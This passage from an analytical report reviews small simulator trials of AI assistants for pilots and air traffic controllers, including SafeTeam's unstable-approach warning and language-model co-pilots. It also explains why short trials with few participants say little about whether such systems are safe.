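The team also worked through possible failures on paper. If the connection to the display breaks, the controller keeps seeing the old order. If an unannounced training flight appears, the controller has to create a strip by hand, and the assistant does not automatically fit the flight into the sequence. Nobody has yet reported how controllers would cope with such failures during live traffic.

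*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) rates the tower assistant at level 5 to 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. It describes AI in cockpits and air traffic operations rooms as still in research and development, which explains why almost all the evidence comes from simulators.

### SafeTeam's warning of unstable approaches

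SafeTeam, another European project, tested a real assistant much like the imaginary tool that warns of an abandoned landing. An approach is "stable" if the aircraft's speed, path, flaps and landing gear are within set limits by the time it is about 1,000 feet above the airfield. The assistant uses machine learning to predict, about 4 miles from the runway, whether the approach will be stable. If it predicts an unstable approach, it shows "stabilize" on the pilot's main display.

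Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches*, tested the assistant with five pilots from three airlines in a research simulator in Munich. Each pilot was to fly an easy, a moderate and a hard approach with the assistant, and three similar ones without it, in random order. Tailwinds, speed instructions from controllers and late turns towards the runway made some approaches harder. The analysis covers 24 approaches.

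| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unstable approaches | 8 of 24, seven of them too fast |
| Unstable approaches the model flagged | 1 of 8 |
| Stable approaches the model flagged | 1 of 16 |
| Unstable approaches the pilot abandoned | 1 of 8 |
| Self-rated situation awareness, from 1 to 11 | 9.6 with the assistant, 8.2 without |
| Self-rated workload, from 0 to 20 | 7.9 with the assistant, 6.5 without (not significant) |

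The prediction model ran during every approach, whether or not the pilot could see its output. It missed seven of the eight unstable approaches, and half of its warnings were wrong. Yet the pilots rated their awareness significantly higher when they had the assistant.

The pilots can hardly have gained that awareness from the warnings, since there were almost none. They may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the approach was going well, which would have been wrong in nearly every unstable approach. They may also have expected an assistant to help. Either way, the result is a good reason to test what pilots know instead of asking them.

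One abandoned approach is not enough to support Beller and colleagues' conclusion that the assistant has the potential to make pilots abandon unstable approaches. They do acknowledge that, when aircraft approached too fast, the assistant did not fully meet its other aim of preventing avoidable go-arounds.

The interviews were more informative. One pilot estimated that a general "stabilize" message adds three seconds, because the pilot must find out which value is wrong. The same pilot worried that a false warning could make a pilot search for a problem that did not exist while another value drifted out of limits. Another pilot wanted the warning at 6 miles instead of 4, to leave time for a correction. For these pilots, a useful explanation might be one word, such as "speed", given earlier.

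SafeTeam also studied Victor5, an existing assistant that project partner DataBeacon created for en-route controllers. Victor5 draws a line between aircraft predicted to pass within 9 miles of each other. SafeTeam's *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023) describes an early test that collected users' opinions through questionnaires. These opinions can guide the design but do not show whether controllers detect conflicts sooner. According to CORDIS, the project also has a design study for an assistant that assesses the risks of drone flights.

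### Language-model assistants and digital co-pilots

Researchers have begun to test language models with pilots in small trials. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a system that estimates a pilot's mental state from brain activity and behaviour, then uses a language model to adapt the pilot's preflight guidance. Eight pilots used it in a virtual-reality cockpit: five recreational pilots, two fighter pilots who were also instructors, and a Black Hawk helicopter pilot. The researchers compared the system with a baseline and with guidance that changed at random.

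With the adaptive guidance, pilots spent more of their time in what the researchers defined as optimal states for memory and perception, and finished their tasks faster. The random condition strengthens the design because it helps separate the benefit of adapting the guidance from the benefit of having any. However, technical faults made some of the brain data from two pilots unusable. Finishing a pre-flight check faster is also not necessarily safer.

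*LeRAAT* (2025) presents an advisory tool for a flight simulator. The tool gives a language model live flight data, the weather and passages from the aircraft's manuals, and shows the resulting recommendations in a window over the cockpit view. Professional pilots took part in an initial evaluation of how relevant the recommendations were. Relevance is a reasonable first check, but advice that pilots find relevant can still hinder them.

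Neither trial tested what happens when a pilot questions a language model's wrong advice. The online loan study suggests this is the most important case, because people who could question a language model rarely kept a correct answer when its advice was wrong.

Larger trials of cockpit assistants are under way. In autumn 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) had 21 commercial pilots test AIR-DA, an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, in a simulator. AIR-DA follows radio exchanges during taxi and take-off, supports decisions in cruise and helps prepare the landing. Each pilot went through three situations, once with and once without the assistant. The researchers recorded eye movements, decisions, workload, awareness and trust.

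DLR's account dates from November 2025, before the data were analysed, and CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* gives no results either. When results are published, readers will need to know whether half the pilots used the assistant in their first run and half in their second, because an emergency is no longer a surprise the second time.

At least one digital co-pilot has been tested in flight, outside the simulator. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) reports the first crewed test flights in the DARWIN project, which included simulated emergencies. "Successfully" means that the flights were completed, not that the pilots' performance measurably improved.

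FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, is also meant to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says that the system's reasoning is traceable and that the pilot makes the decisions. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA chose it in 2026 as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition for AI systems in aviation. There appear to be no published results from tests with pilots.

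Outside aviation, published trials of conversational assistants with trained operators are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from the display experiments with ship navigators and nuclear operators, who could not ask the system questions.

### How far online results transfer

The table compares an online study with two of these trials and with live work.

| | Online loan study | MAHALO | SafeTeam's approaches | Live work |
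|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Laypeople | Controllers with 17 to 21 years' experience on average | Airline pilots | Licensed operators |
| Time pressure | Little | One conflict at a time; software did the routine work | A continuous approach | From hours to seconds |
| Failures | 3 of 10 recommendations wrong | No deliberately wrong advice | 7 of 8 unstable approaches missed | Rare, if the system is fit for use |
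| Exposure | 10 decisions | 18 pieces of advice | About three approaches with the assistant | Years |

Expertise seems to change how people respond to explanations. In the loan study, explanations led laypeople to follow the advice more often. Explanations did not have this effect on the controllers in MAHALO, probably because they could compare the system's plan with their own. Operators may therefore be harder to persuade than laypeople in familiar situations, but they could respond more like laypeople in an unusual emergency, where they have no ready plan.

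Student controllers are also an imperfect substitute for professionals. ARTIMATION, a project related to MAHALO, showed three kinds of explanation to 11 professional controllers and 10 student controllers. Cocchioni and colleagues report that the professionals were generally less optimistic than the students that the visual explanations would improve performance. The professionals thought explanations would be more useful for planning than for urgent conflicts.

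Some findings from online studies of laypeople probably also apply to trained operators. SafeTeam's pilots, like laypeople, were unreliable when rating their own awareness. Operators also want explanations. Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that pilots in a study of a system that recommends diversion airports wanted to know the reasons for a recommendation and the system's limits before relying on it. But wanting an explanation is not evidence that it improves decisions, either for pilots or for laypeople.

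The rarity of failures is the hardest condition to reproduce. If an assistant is wrong once in 500 recommendations, a controller who receives 18 in a trial has less than a 4 percent chance of seeing an error. Researchers therefore have to add errors, but participants who have seen several will start looking for more. A better design gives every operator a long run of good advice followed by a single unexpected error. With 32 controllers, this would yield 32 observations of how people respond to a first failure. If 24 of them missed it, the true miss rate would probably lie between about 57 and 89 percent, an imprecise but still alarming estimate.

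### Why a few hours are not enough

At 20 recommendations per shift, the same controller would see an error about once every 25 shifts. Checking the other 499 recommendations takes effort and finds nothing wrong, so the controller will probably check less as the weeks pass. A three-hour trial cannot show this, because the system is new, the participants know that researchers are watching them, and they have little time to become bored.

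Controllers in a trial also still have the skills they built up by working without the system. If manual skill declines through lack of use, as Bainbridge argued, the loss will appear only after the assistant has done the work for months. The pilot study that Bramble cited suggests that new users can also take months to get better at using a system, so a short trial may underestimate an assistant's benefits as well as its risks.

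SafeTeam presents Victor5 as a way to handle more traffic in the same airspace. If managers respond to a lower workload by giving each controller more aircraft, controllers may lose the time they had in the simulator to read explanations.

To measure these changes, researchers would have to test the same operators without the assistant, once before it is introduced and again after, say, three, six and twelve months, and compare them with colleagues who had not used it. They could also record how often operators opened an explanation or asked a question, and include one unexpected failure in each test. Airline pilots already return to simulators for regular checks, so airlines could add these tests without building a separate programme.

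### What small trials can establish

A small trial is good for finding common problems. If a confusing message misleads 30 percent of pilots, a trial with five pilots has an 83 percent chance of including at least one who is misled. If the message misleads only 5 percent, the chance falls to 23 percent. The missed arrows in HAIKU's tower and the three seconds lost to "stabilize" were worth fixing, even if few people reported them.

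Small trials can also disprove strong claims. If SafeTeam's model could detect 90 percent of unstable approaches like those in the trial, the chance of it detecting at most one of eight would be less than one in a million. The approaches were not fully independent, since each pilot flew several, but no reasonable adjustment for that would make the 90 percent figure plausible. The data are compatible with a true detection rate from under 1 percent to about 53 percent, so they are a poor basis for estimating that rate.

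Small trials provide the weakest evidence when the question is whether a system is safe. If all 21 pilots in the AIR-DA study avoided a particular dangerous error, up to 13 percent of pilots might still commit it. Even if 300 pilots avoided the error, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, which is far too high for an error that could cause a crash.
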